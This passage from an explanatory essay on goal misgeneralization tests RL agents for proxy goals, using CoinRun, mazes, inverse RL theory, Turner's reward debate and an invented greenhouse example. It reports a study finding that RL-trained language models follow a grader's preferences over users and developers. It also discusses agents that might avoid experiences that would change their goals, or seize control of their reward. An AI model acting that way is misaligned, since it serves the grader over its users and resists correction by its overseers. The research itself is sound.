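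The best maze agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained against high-regret levels come closest to meeting all four premises. They earned high returns on levels where the cheese was away from the corner. The researchers tested those levels separately and measured visits to the corner. The returns of agents trained without such levels show how little a mouse that seeks the corner earns on them by accident. The XLand agent that changed course when its goal changed is also a good case, although it could be following the description of the goal rather than pursuing reward.

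### More proxies than tests

Someone can always propose another proxy. An agent that collects a moved coin might be going to anything round or anything yellow. Langosco and colleagues note that the agent that ran past the coin might have been heading for any tall wall that faces left. They needed another test, with a permeable wall, to rule this out.

Researchers met this problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes a harmless ambiguity from one that matters.

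The harmless kind, representational unidentifiability, comes mostly from the choice of units. If $R$ is a reward function, then $aR + c$ leads to the same optimal behaviour for any constant $c$ and any positive $a$. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore behaves like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include constant rewards in this category. If every state gives the same reward, every policy is optimal, so no behaviour can rule out a constant reward.

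Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has seen. In one example, an agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square, $y$, may also have a smaller reward. Moving the walls settles the question, because the agent's route in one new maze shows that $y$ has some value, and in another the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11.

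If the observer can choose any rules of movement, the number of experiments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, and one experiment can pair up all the remaining candidates and halve their number. With 100 states, seven experiments find the most valuable state and another seven find the least valuable.

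The observer then makes the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is roughly indifferent. Seven more rounds determine every value to within 1% of the range, for a total of about 21 experiments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also treats multiple tasks as the remedy. It points out that even if a person and the agent act together, the ambiguity remains as long as there is only one environment.

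In theory, well-chosen environments can eliminate many rival goals quickly. The theory assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer has a complete list of states. In practice, trained networks make mistakes, and a goal such as "anything yellow" may cover objects that no test has included.

Amin and Singh also consider an observer limited to a fixed set of environments, who can do no better than try them all. In ordinary CoinRun, an observer who tried all four billion seeds still could not tell whether the agent was going to the coin or going right.

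Some proxies are also more plausible than others. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition allows an observer to rank possible goals after watching a path $\tau$:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

After we see an agent's path, the plausibility of a goal $R$ is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand times how well it explains the path. A contrived goal, such as "go to the coin unless exactly three enemies are in view", starts with little plausibility. But if two goals explain every path equally well, testing on more levels never changes their relative plausibility. The comparison then depends only on their initial plausibility, which should reflect what networks tend to learn. Brown and Young, who tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, try to predict this from how an agent was trained.

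A search for high-regret levels, like the one in the maze games, works without naming the proxies. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the agent's regret is at most 0.05 on every level, then no proxy it follows lowers its return by more than 0.05 on any of those levels. However, a search may miss the level where regret is highest.

### Behaviour and inner aims

Even a perfect set of tests would not settle what an agent aims at internally. Two networks could make the same moves on every level, one because it represents the cheese as a goal and the other because it has learned many habits.

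Even without an answer to this question, the four premises support a conclusion about where the agent goes when the target moves, which is often what its users need to know. An inner difference matters in practice if it would make the agent behave differently in some other situation, and researchers can then design tests to find that situation.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback. The agent may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator is always right in training. An honest agent and a simulating agent would give the same answers until the evaluator made a mistake. A test in which the experimenter knows the evaluator is wrong could tell them apart.

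Looking inside the network can help, but it doesn't replace such tests. The coin detector in CoinRun would have suggested the wrong answer. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found several goals that depended on the maze, and they conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the network pursue it. This network may have no single goal, but researchers can still describe the levels on which it goes to the cheese.

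The objection is stronger for predictions beyond the tested levels, where an agent that represents a goal could behave very differently from one that has a collection of habits. A high score gives no reason to expect one behaviour over the other.

### Turner's argument about reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that algorithms like PPO won't generally produce one. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but that doesn't by itself give the agent any thoughts about reward.

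Turner argues that training need not favour agents that seek reward, even though it favours those that get a lot of it, because selection for reward is equally selection for whatever goes along with it. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also gives the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

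Turner's argument is compatible with the four premises, which concern what earns reward, not the number the training algorithm receives. An ordinary Procgen agent never observes that number, so it couldn't respond if the number changed. His example of the red object also supports the second premise. If training favours everything that correlates with reward, the experimenter has to separate those things to learn which one the agent follows.

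More capable systems are harder to judge. In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore tend to select the first approach. Steve Byrnes replies that reward and task completion may coincide in the system's first few examples, so it might come to want task completion. An agent that understands its situation might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

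Lukas Finnveden adds that the outcome depends on how the two differ. He finds Byrnes's account plausible if they differ only when the AI seizes control of its reward, but less plausible if they always differ slightly. This is similar to the question of how common distinguishing levels must be in the mazes.

Experimenters can test this in language models, which can learn about their graders by reading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The method, which is closely equivalent to moving the coin, instils two opposing beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, then measures the difference in behaviour.

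In its evaluations, models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. This tendency increased during the training of OpenAI's o3 on some coding and alignment tasks. In one hand-picked example, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones.

These results are some evidence against extending Turner's claim to language models. But a model may follow a grader because it treats the grader as the best guide to what counts as a good answer, which is different from pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pretraining would affect his claim.

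### One change at a time

To design a test that meets the four premises, the experimenter first lists the features that the generator keeps constant around the target, such as its position, its colour and the objects next to it. Each feature is a possible proxy. The experimenter then makes one set of levels for each feature, changing only that feature and keeping the layouts the same as in a set of ordinary levels. A final set changes all the features together, in case some failures appear only when several change at once.

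This requires more control over the generator than a random seed provides.

Before testing the agent, the experimenter should run two scripted policies on each level, one that goes to the target and one that follows the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a criterion from work on reward hacking, under which a reward function and its proxy are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If they don't rank the two scripted policies in opposite orders on a level, that level is unlikely to reveal which goal the agent follows.

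The experimenter then scores every run on both the reward and the proxy, even though the proxy earns the agent nothing. A low reward with a high proxy score suggests that the agent is pursuing the wrong target, while low scores on both suggest that it has lost skill. Running the same agent with the target hidden shows how much reward it gets by accident.

The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference will count. They should also test several training seeds, because networks trained with the same code can follow different features, and report the results separately for each type of level.

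### An invented agent in a greenhouse

Suppose an agent looks after a simulated greenhouse. Each level has five plants, and the agent earns 1 point for watering the one that is wilting. Watering any plant ends the episode. In training, the wilting plant always stood under the only lamp and in the only red pot, so the lamp and the pot are both possible proxies.

The experimenter tests the agent on 200 levels of each type. If only the lamp or the red pot moves, it goes to a healthy plant. If both move, they go to different healthy plants. The table gives the share of levels on which the agent waters each plant.

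| Level type | Wilting plant (reward) | Plant under the lamp | Plant in the red pot | Any other plant | No plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 92% | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Lamp moved | 88% | 5% | 88% | 2% | 5% |
| Red pot moved | 29% | 29% | 63% | 3% | 5% |
| Both moved | 12% | 6% | 75% | 2% | 5% |

The agent's 92% on ordinary levels shows that it is competent, but an agent pursuing any of the three goals would score the same there. Moving the lamp lowers the score by only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Moving the red pot lowers it to 29%, and the agent usually waters the plant in the red pot instead of the one that earns the reward. It still waters a plant on 95% of levels, so its skills are intact.

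The experimenter then makes the wilting plant look healthy and repeats the levels with the red pot moved. The agent waters the same plant on 25% of these levels, versus 29% when it could see the wilting leaves. The standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so there is no clear sign that the leaves affect its choice. When both features move, the agent scores below the 20% it would get by choosing a plant at random.

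An overall average would hide most of this. If the generator put the red pot on a healthy plant in only 1% of levels, the average would be 91.4% instead of 92%. Averaging the four rows equally gives 55%, which a clumsy agent trying to water the right plant could also score.

Suppose the experimenter trains the agent further with the lamp and the red pot in random places. On the same four types of level, the agent now waters the wilting plant 91%, 90%, 89% and 88% of the time. With the leaves disguised and the red pot moved, it waters that plant only 21% of the time, which is close to chance. All four premises now hold for the lamp and the pot, so the experimenter can conclude that the agent tracks the wilting plant when those features move. The agent may still be following brown leaves, which the experimenter could test with a healthy plant that has brown leaves.
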